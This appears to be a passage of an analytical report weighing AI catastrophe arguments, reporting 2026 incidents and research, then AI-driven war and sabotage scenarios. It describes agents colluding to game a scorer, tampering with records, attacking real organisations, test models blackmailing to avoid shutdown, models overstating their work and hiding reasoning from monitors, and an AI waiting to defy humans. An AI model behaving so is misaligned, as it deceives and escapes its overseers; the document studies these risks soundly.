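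Woodward's reading also leaves out that the agents were pursuing a goal. OpenAI's repair of the affected system in early July incidentally erased the agents' messages to each other, but by 8 July they had found another way to communicate. A mere malfunction would have been more likely to stop. The agents' goal had drifted from the one OpenAI intended. OpenAI wanted them to solve the tasks, but they worked to make the scorer accept their answers. OpenAI found that this kind of elaborate cheating had become more common during the training of the main model involved, and that the training had rewarded it. This small-scale misalignment supports the second premise.

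Support for the third premise is mixed. The agents sought access and passwords because these were useful for passing the test. Some went further and stopped working on their own tasks to gather access that might help the group, which is the closest thing in the incident to an independent drive for power. But the agents showed little sign of self-preservation. According to Greenblatt, agents even recruited others to end their own runs early so that the group could learn how the scorer responded. Ending one run is a small loss when hundreds of copies carry on, so this doesn't prove that a model would accept permanent shutdown. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, mainly to get past the scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

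The agents also behaved differently from one another. Some read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. One recognised that it had no permission to attack a real company and paused, but it treated a "GO" from another agent of equal standing as authorisation and went ahead. A group of agents can therefore do things that many of its members would have declined to do alone, and testing them one at a time could miss this.

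The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model got into the real systems of an outside organisation. These six runs made up three incidents and affected three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The models had instructions to break into a target, and they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

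The models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. The next suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic found no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It also warns against concluding much from three cases that were not set up as an experiment.

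That account depends on logs that include the models' own comments on what they were doing. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, points out that Anthropic's earlier research found advanced models "very often hide their true thought processes", so the logs can't rule out a hidden aim. But nothing in them suggests one, and the false belief about the simulation explains most of what happened.

The incidents also bear on whether people would correct such failures in time. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, and he was optimistic partly because he hoped people would respond to them. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, but it had responded poorly to earlier signs. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't grasp what this meant,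 and the tests resumed. After the attack the company paused some training, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

OpenAI already had tools that might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The company estimates that its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day beforehand, but nobody was running it on these tests. In a later experiment, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the same instructions and surrounding software as in ordinary ChatGPT. These findings are encouraging about what developers can do to control their systems, but the unused monitoring suggests they won't always do it.

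### Whether good behaviour carries over

Carlsmith's most disputed premise is the third, about how hard it is to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways. Developers can't train a system in every situation it will meet, so its good behaviour in training has to carry over to new situations. The autonomous-threat scenario requires a system that behaves well only where its developers have tested it.

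In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal, or avoid shutdown, by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 did something wrong 22 percent of the time. Training it on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Adding the AI's reasons for behaving well to the examples lowered it to about 3 percent, and using a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

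A different kind of training did just as well with a small fraction of the data. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI learned to resist temptation even though it never faces any in the examples. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose back to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

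The obvious remedy, training on dilemmas like the ones in the test, improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues point out that this kind of training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

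Other results are mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in closely related settings, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. Documents about well-behaved AI made no substantial difference to its behaviour in realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived later training. The models and documents differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but a method that works at one company may fail at another.

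In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems design training to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on tests that the AI had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Existing tests can measure these failures, but the study doesn't address the harder problem of a system that conceals an aim from the tests.

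Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier summary in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", since efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Anthropic's newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning may miss more. He noted that OpenAI had similarly found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

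Everyday use shows smaller failures. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that overstate what they have accomplished, sometimes persuasively enough to fool an AI reviewer told to look for exactly that. By contrast, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about alignment in the future. A model that can't overpower anyone has little to gain from trying, so its good conduct is limited evidence about a model that could.

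The events of 2026 make the first two premises in Carlsmith's chain look close to settled. Companies have built agents that plan over days, find unknown flaws in software and divide up work, and they plainly have strong incentives to build more. The least certain of his three properties is an understanding of the wider situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems know they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Two of Anthropic's three models were confused about something very similar.

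If the first two premises are certain and Carlsmith's other figures are unchanged, the risk is 9.9 percent. That figure depends heavily on the third premise. Someone impressed by the results of Kutasov and colleagues might lower that premise from 40 to 20 percent, which would reduce the risk to 4.9 percent, while someone more impressed by Lindsey's summary might raise it to 60 percent, which would increase the risk to 14.8 percent. The published evidence doesn't clearly favour either estimate, but it counts against near-certainty either way, because some alignment training carries over surprisingly far and some barely carries over at all.

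### Whether language models can get that far

The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the argument's fourth premise. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that the models will design superior successors as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. In his view, the Hugging Face attack was simple negligence, like putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway hoping one will win a navigation contest. He expects more "cyber mayhem" but doesn't expect extinction.

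Newport is right about the negligence, as OpenAI's own account of its missing safeguards confirms. But negligence and loss of control are compatible explanations. Carlsmith assumes that some developers will be careless, and one of the main ways the scenario could begin is with a careless developer who has a more capable system.

His view of the technology fits 2026 less well. One reader replied that in early 2026 the leading models scored no more than 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, and that by September they had completely solved it. Another reader answered that such benchmarks measure well-packaged knowledge and not raw intelligence, which is a fair warning about any single test. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not answering test questions when they found flaws that the software's makers had missed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI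 systems did a real piece of AI research better than experienced people who had a working day to spend on it. These systems are a long way from redesigning themselves into a superintelligence, but the first steps of what Newport calls a trope are now happening.

He could still be right that some essential ingredient is missing. Fast progress so far doesn't prove that it will continue, and nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence. A second reader of Newport's post argued that one is impossible because Gödel's theorem leaves some mathematical truths beyond the reach of any machine with fixed axioms. But the scenario only needs a system far better than people at nearly all tasks, which could still have many blind spots.

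The case that AI itself would destroy humanity may not require superintelligence. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and it allows for many systems acting at once. Newport's argument is therefore much stronger against MIRI, whose case depends on superintelligence, than against Carlsmith.

### How it would be done, and who would keep the lights on

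Another of Newport's readers makes the common complaint that these warnings never describe how AI would kill everybody. An AI has no body, and even a nuclear war might leave survivors. One reply was that a hostile system could shut down electricity, water and communications, and that food would then run out within weeks and most people would starve within months.

MIRI's example of Go suggests a more general reply. An amateur playing against the best program can't say which move will be decisive, but can be quite sure of losing. Similarly, if a system is much better than people at strategy, we should expect them not to foresee its plan. This argument has some force, but Go has fixed rules, and the program had played itself millions of times. An AI could not practise taking over the world in this way, and a plan that depends on real laboratories, weather and people can fail for reasons that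 even a very intelligent system could not foresee. The lack of a detailed account should lower confidence in the fourth premise without refuting it.

Carlsmith lists some advantages that AI systems would have in an open conflict. Germs don't affect them, they may be able to copy themselves to safety, and they may have no location that anyone could threaten to strike in retaliation. Humans have the advantage that nearly all the world's infrastructure is built for them. Carlsmith's argument ends with people permanently losing power, which could happen while most of them were still alive, so the complaint is a stronger objection to predictions of extinction than to predictions of lost control.

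The obvious flaw in the starvation plan is that computers depend on people to run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken parts. If the drug-research system in the invented story killed three billion people, it might also destroy itself, because the survivors could be too few or too frightened to keep its data centre running.

Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system with long-term aims could have good reason to behave well for a long time after its release, until open defiance was worth the risk. In *AI 2027*, the killing starts only in mid-2030, when the AI has factories that no longer need people. The objection is therefore mostly about timing, which makes it worth tracking how much of the physical economy could run without human labour.

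Waiting also has risks for the AI, however. Companies replace their models often, so a system that plans to wait ten years may be replaced within two. It would have to pass its aims on to its successors, as Agent-4 does, or act before it was ready. A system with poor judgement might act too early, and although the attempt would probably fail, it could kill a great many people first.

### Why an AI would not simply live and let live

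The remaining objections are that an AI might not want to destroy humanity, even if it could. One hope is that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is right and do it. Carlsmith doubts this. He argues that if a system is programmed to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will help it lose more skilfully, not lead it to see that it ought to win. A system could understand what people mean by "good" without caring about it, as the history of intelligent and ruthless humans suggests.

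A better objection is that fighting uses resources and risks damage, since even a much weaker opponent can do a lot of harm when it is desperate. A system clever enough to defeat humanity could presumably find a way to achieve its goals with less risk and effort. Most of the species that humans could wipe out are still here, because people find them useful, keep out of their way or never notice them. A misaligned AI might likewise trade with people, avoid them or ignore them.

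This is a good reason to doubt that misalignment leads automatically to extinction, and it bears on the fifth premise. But being ignored isn't always safe. People have cleared forests without any ill will towards the animals that lived there. Carlsmith makes the same point about AI, which could harm humans without hating them if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. Unlike most wild animals, humans can also switch an AI off or build a rival to it, which gives a misaligned system a reason to pay attention to them early.

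Trade protects people only while they have something to offer that the AI can't make more cheaply or simply take. If a worker needs a hectare of land to live on, and machines could produce more from that hectare than the worker does, the AI would lose output every year by leaving the worker the land. It would do so only if taking the land would lose it even more. Carlsmith allows that humans and misaligned systems might share power for a while, for instance if neither could defeat the other without ruinous losses. He doubts this would last, because a system with long-term aims would keep looking for ways to increase its share. He also thinks it unwise to rely on a much stronger system having reasons to be nice.

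Whether such a peace could hold would depend on how quickly the balance of power shifted. The philosopher Simon Goldstein has modelled a war between AI and humans as a failure to reach a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. If the AI were growing stronger every month, people would have little reason to believe its promises about next year, and good reason to try to shut it down while they still could. The AI could foresee that and might strike first, even if it would have been content to share.

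## Judging the case that states would go to war over AI

Goldstein's argument about shifting power comes from the study of war between states, where it helps answer the old question of why governments fight. War destroys lives and property that the two sides could have kept. If both can roughly foresee how a war would end, they should be able to agree on something like that result without fighting, and both would be better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that essentially two things can prevent rational leaders from reaching such a deal.

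One reason states fight rather than compromise is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it struck at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But saying so would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan, so Russia saw no need to compromise. AI could make such misjudgements more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count planes or missiles, so two governments could both expect to win.

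The other obstacle is a commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because no higher authority would punish it for breaking its word. Its rival may then launch a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later. This can happen even when both sides agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives perfectly.

### A worked example

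Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year to whoever holds it. A gain next year counts for 0.9 times as much as the same gain this year, so owning the prize for ever is worth 10 today. War would settle ownership for good, but each side would lose 1 from the fighting, whoever won. Today each side has an even chance of winning, so war now is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. Splitting the prize equally for ever would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer to split it.

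Now suppose that the rival will be stronger from next year on. The most it can offer this year to avoid a war is the whole prize, worth 1. After that it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the falling side with only what a war would be worth to it by then. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.9, a war next year will be worth 10 × 0.1 − 1 = 0 to the falling side. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and fighting now is worth 4, so the falling side attacks.

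| Rival's chance of winning from next year | Value of waiting | Value of war now | What the falling side does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.15 | 4 | Waits |
| 0.567 | 4 | 4 | Could do either |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 4 | Attacks |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4 | Attacks |

In general, the falling side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor of 0.9, and c is the cost of war to the falling side. With the numbers above, the rival's later chance must exceed about 0.567 for the falling side to attack.

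Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects the rival to attack it later. The rival would promise moderation to avoid a war that would hurt it too, but once it is stronger, it will have every reason to break that promise.

The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the rival's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, the falling side never attacks, even though it ends up with nothing, because each year waiting is worth a little more than fighting.

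The damage a war would do can also keep the peace. If the damage to the falling side would exceed 4, no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile, because that side can always take this year's prize and give in afterwards. But the damage needed to deter an attack depends on the size of the prize. Destruction that would be absurd to accept in a quarrel over an island might look bearable to a government that thinks its own survival is at stake.

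All these calculations depend on the shift the falling side expects. If its leaders expect the rival's chance to reach 0.9, they attack, even if the AI project that frightened them would never have worked. They may attack even if they are unsure. Suppose they think the rival's chance may jump to 0.9 next year or stay at 0.5. With a war cost of 1, they attack if they put the probability of the jump above one in six. With a war cost of 3, they attack if they put it above 44 percent.

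The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk war, but they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. He concludes that fear of a future shift in power probably works in combination with other causes. If states believe that power will shift towards whoever leads in AI, that belief could therefore make war more likely without being enough to start one.

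### An AI in the rival's place

In the autonomous-threat scenario, the rising rival is the AI itself. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives several reasons to expect the AI's power to grow unusually fast. AI improves with more data and computing power, some of its abilities appear suddenly, and it can help build better AI. In the example, the rival might go from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step instead of eight.

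The obvious compromises may not help, because they would also shift power. Agreeing to have an off switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute with humans, while letting it improve itself a little would weaken the humans. States have the same trouble with strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. This led to a war both sides had wanted to avoid.

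Much of this carries over to two governments competing over AI. A sudden advance could shift power between them just as quickly, and any deal about chips or data centres would also help decide which government is stronger later. The strength of both kinds of rival is also hard to measure. Goldstein notes that nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war.

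But governments have ways of limiting a war that an AI and humanity may lack. Goldstein borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies often stop at limits both recognise, such as a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon. China and the United States fought each other in Korea without extending the war to each other's territory. Both countries have cities, civilians and borders that a tacit agreement could protect, but an AI might have none and so gain nothing from such an agreement.

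The cause of the conflict also differs. Better alignment could remove an AI's reason to fight humans, but it might make war between governments more likely, because rivals would have more to fear from an AI weapon that works as intended.

Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. A much stronger system would not need to bargain with people. A government with a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to defeat or disarm every rival, might not need to bargain either. The human-conflict scenario therefore depends heavily on whether other governments expect someone to get such a lead.

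### Sabotage instead of war

A government that fears a rival's AI might damage the AI rather than fight a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that any state trying to monopolise superintelligence will provoke sabotage by the others. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

A state would begin with espionage. Once its spies know what the rival is building, its hackers or agents inside the project can secretly tamper with the training data, the model or the chip factories, so that the finished AI is disappointing. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If secret methods fail, the state can openly attack data centres and power supplies, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a last resort, it can threaten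 targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think defence against this is close to hopeless. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. The bunker would also be extremely hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

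In the worked example, sabotage gives the falling side a third choice. If sabotage can keep the rival's chance of winning at 0.5 with smaller losses than a war would bring, the falling side has no reason to start one. A rival that foresees this also has less reason to race.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to bring down its government or end its status as a great power. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence.

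Delaney's figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a serious delay | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 25% |

Most of the danger of war comes from the outcome in the third row, which is not much less likely than the one Hendrycks and colleagues predict. That outcome wouldn't always lead to war, because the United States might carry on in better-protected data centres, but the sabotage could start a war even though it is meant as a substitute for one.

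The first weak point in the case is that China might not detect the danger in time. Delaney notes that many influential people there doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Even excellent spies would learn only what a project was doing, and it is much harder to predict what the resulting AI could do. On the other hand, a rapid improvement in AI would probably still take months or years, and American companies are unlikely to keep it secret.

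Critics also object that there is no clear line at which China ought to act, since the United States could add computing power gradually and never give China an obvious occasion to respond. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would. China could also start with small acts of sabotage, which would show the Americans where its limits were while there was still time to negotiate.

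That answer works only if both sides read the signals correctly. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might mistake a serious one for a bluff. They might also feel that giving in would look weak. In a war game described in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), states losing the race to superintelligence regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But players in a game risk nothing by attacking, so real leaders would probably be more careful.

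The United States could try to remove the motive for sabotage by promising not to threaten China's survival, but such a promise faces the commitment problem. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that a penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh the gains from a decisive advantage, and a sum that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer. The leaders who made the promise may also lose office, or change their minds once they have overwhelming power. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might itself help states make binding commitments, but it may not be able to do so before the danger arises.

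The promise doesn't have to be completely believable, though. China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy the Chinese state. Suppose China gives each of these a 60 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 22 percent, above the one-in-six threshold in the worked example. If American reassurance lowers the chance that the United States would use its advantage this way to 40 percent, the chance of all three falls to 14 percent, below the threshold. These invented numbers illustrate why Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could be enough to prevent an attack.

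### Taiwan

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper from June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks that China could respond to a much more immediate American lead in AI. His main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected others to match it within 6 to 18 months. Ferguson compares this period with 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He argues that Xi Jinping may want to act before the Americans can launch a disastrous cyberattack on China, unless Xi trusts them to restrain themselves.

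China's obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and TSMC, the Taiwanese company whose factories make the advanced chips it lacks. Ferguson says this might not take an invasion. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, and the United States would have to decide whether to fight over that. The war with Iran has used up a large share of some American munitions, which makes a challenge more tempting. He believes such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume.

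The two countries might fail to share the chips because of a commitment problem. Powell (2006) showed that disputes over prizes that look impossible to divide, which are often given as a cause of war, are better understood as commitment problems. Chips are easy to divide, since the governments could agree on how many each country may buy, but neither can guarantee that it will still respect the agreement once the chips have put it ahead. American export controls already limit China's share, so China has little reason to rely on American goodwill.

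In the worked example, even a temporary lead can cause a war, so waiting for an American lead to pass could be dangerous for China. Suppose the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.9 next year and returns to 0.5 the year after. A war next year would be worth 9 − 1 = 8 to the rival, while peace would be worth at most 6.4, because its bargaining position is about to get worse. The rival would therefore attack while it could, and the other side, foreseeing this, would want to attack first. If war reduced each side's payoff by 2 instead of 1, the rival would do better to keep the peace.

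Burdette and Demelash reach a similar conclusion by a different route. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more or less tempting. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM focuses on the state that is behind, but this finding suggests that the leader might also attack.

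The history Ferguson uses is somewhat reassuring on this point. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years but did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. Ferguson credits the Truman administration's self-restraint and doubts that today's leaders have as much.

His evidence about China is thinner. He infers what Xi fears mostly from the situation and from what he calls the paranoid psychology of Marxist-Leninist leaders. He also quotes an article in which China's head of state security calls for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and for efforts to prevent those risks, but an official who wasn't thinking about war could have written the same thing. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October, found that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China also claimed Taiwan long before language models became a concern. If it would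 move against the island anyway, AI would be at most a risk factor, perhaps affecting the timing.

### Why AI may not win wars

The strongest reason to doubt all these scenarios is that AI may never provide the advantage that governments would be fighting over. In Perry World House and RAND's collection, Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to cancel the effects of nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that AI had made extremely rich and well armed would face the same danger in invading any nuclear-armed enemy.

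To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them or to stop almost all of them from arriving. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 hidden launchers, independently of the others, there is still a 39 percent chance that at least one survives. A real strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, such as tracking submarines and hitting moving trucks, and nobody could rehearse it.

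The defender could also make an attacker's task harder, even without advanced AI. Fearon suggests adding decoys, choosing routes at random and keeping command systems off any network an enemy could reach. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a desperate state might smuggle bombs into the enemy's country as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon admits that AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat all these measures, but he considers such AI fanciful.

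*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for Perry World House by the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), extends the argument to conventional war. Weisiger points out that even brilliant plans are gambles. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on the French and British being slow to see where the main attack was coming from. If they had seen it sooner, they could have encircled the German army. Even a perfect intelligence could only pick the best gamble. New weapons also provoke new defences, as in Ukraine, where both sides protect themselves from drones with electronic jamming and netting. And winning battles did not allow the United States to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq.

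Ferguson's own account of the Iran war supports this. AI helped the United States hit a great many targets very quickly, but when he wrote in June, the United States still could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed with threats, mines and a few drones.

If Fearon and Weisiger are right, two numbers in the worked example change. The rival's chance of winning rises much less than the falling side fears, and the losses from a war between nuclear powers are far greater than 4. Either change could be enough to prevent war.

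The argument is weaker, however, for places such as Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. Fearon expects AI to be useful for seizing or defending territory that is not vital to a nuclear power, and he notes that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on the island. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves. But he also says that nuclear weapons turn a great-power conflict into something like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can prevail. That could favour China, which may well care more about Taiwan than the United States does.

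Fearon's argument also assumes that each nuclear power keeps its weapons well hidden and adapts in time. If AI made some of these weapons easier to find, states would rush to build more or to move them, and he concedes that this rush could itself be dangerous.

### Whether leaders would believe it

Weisiger concludes that preventive wars over AI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree with him about AI's limits. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon's chapter, argues that what leaders believe about AI will decide whether they attack, whatever the technology can really do.

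Some leaders do seem to expect a great deal from AI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Ferguson quotes his Treasury secretary saying that failing to win would mean "game over". Politicians exaggerate, and neither remark shows what the speaker would do in a crisis, but Chinese officials have to guess how seriously to take them. Chinese observers may also overestimate how much control the state has over AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

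Such beliefs seem to affect what people recommend. RAND ran exercises in which participants had to advise the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This doesn't show that they would have started a war, but officials who skip those procedures lose a chance to discover that they are wrong.

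Warning governments about how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack seem more reasonable. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND study of preventive attacks, raises the question of whether it is better to warn policymakers or to say little and hope for the best. Saying little is also risky, because leaders who learn about a rival's breakthrough only when it happens will have less time to think. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what the other side's AI can do. That is a reason to tell governments about AI's limits as well as its powers.

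Even a leader who believed the most extravagant predictions about AI would also have to believe that a war now would be bearable before attacking. An AI that might neutralise the enemy's nuclear weapons next year leaves them usable this year, so such a leader would have good reason to try sabotage or negotiation first. There is less reason to hold back if the countries are already fighting about something else, because they are already suffering much of the harm that war brings. Delaney argues that once Americans and Chinese were killing each other in Taiwan, an attack on data centres in the United States would no longer seem so outlandish.

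## Judging the case that AI would mislead or speed states into war

A government can also go to war over a false claim, or before anyone has had time to check whether a claim is true. AI could contribute to either mistake, even if nobody expects AI to change the balance of power. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's error.

### The Chinese ship

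Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that during the war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, an American military headquarters, asked a chatbot to analyse the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Raw Story's summary of the CNN report, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which went up the chain of command.

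The military planned to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Accounts differ on what the analyst did. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst discovered that the report came from AI. But in CNN's own words, reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), the analyst put the report together and other officials found the error. Biddle also says the analyst wrote the report. The Jerusalem Post was summarising CNN and seems to have misread it. In CNN's version, the analyst was the person closest to the chatbot but missed the mistake, which the other officials caught almost too late.

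All of CNN's sources are unnamed, and some parts of the story have more of them than others.

| Claim | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, including one of those who described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |

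The Pentagon and the analyst's command declined to comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The outline of the story is fairly well supported, but the claim that it almost started a war is one person's opinion.

Boarding a ship is still a long way from nuclear war. The newsletter post *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that American special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in December 2025, removed Chinese-made parts that they believed were meant for Iran's missile programme, and let the ship go. A 1993 incident is an even closer precedent. The United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the two countries did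 not fight.

A boarding in 2026 would have been more dangerous than either of these, because the United States was already at war in the region and the accusation was about nuclear weapons. If, to use invented numbers, it had a 10 percent chance of leading to fighting between American and Chinese forces, and that fighting had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the overall risk of nuclear war would have been one in a thousand. That would be an appalling risk to run because of a misread manifest, but nuclear war would still have been very unlikely.

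### The false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union had a more frightening false alarm in which no chatbot was involved. On 26 September 1983, its new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he didn't entirely trust the new system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

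It is unclear how close this came to war, since Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do if he had reported an attack. But the alarm was about a nuclear attack already under way, whereas the report about the ship concerned its cargo, and Petrov had much less time.

Petrov did, however, have one advantage over the officers who received the report about the ship. He knew that his warning came from a machine and knew some of the machine's weaknesses, while the officers seem to have learned only at the last moment that a chatbot was involved. Brittiney V argues that the analyst's second use of AI did most of the harm, because officers assume that a person has checked anything in the format of a finished intelligence report. That is plausible, although a mistaken report by a human would have had the same format.

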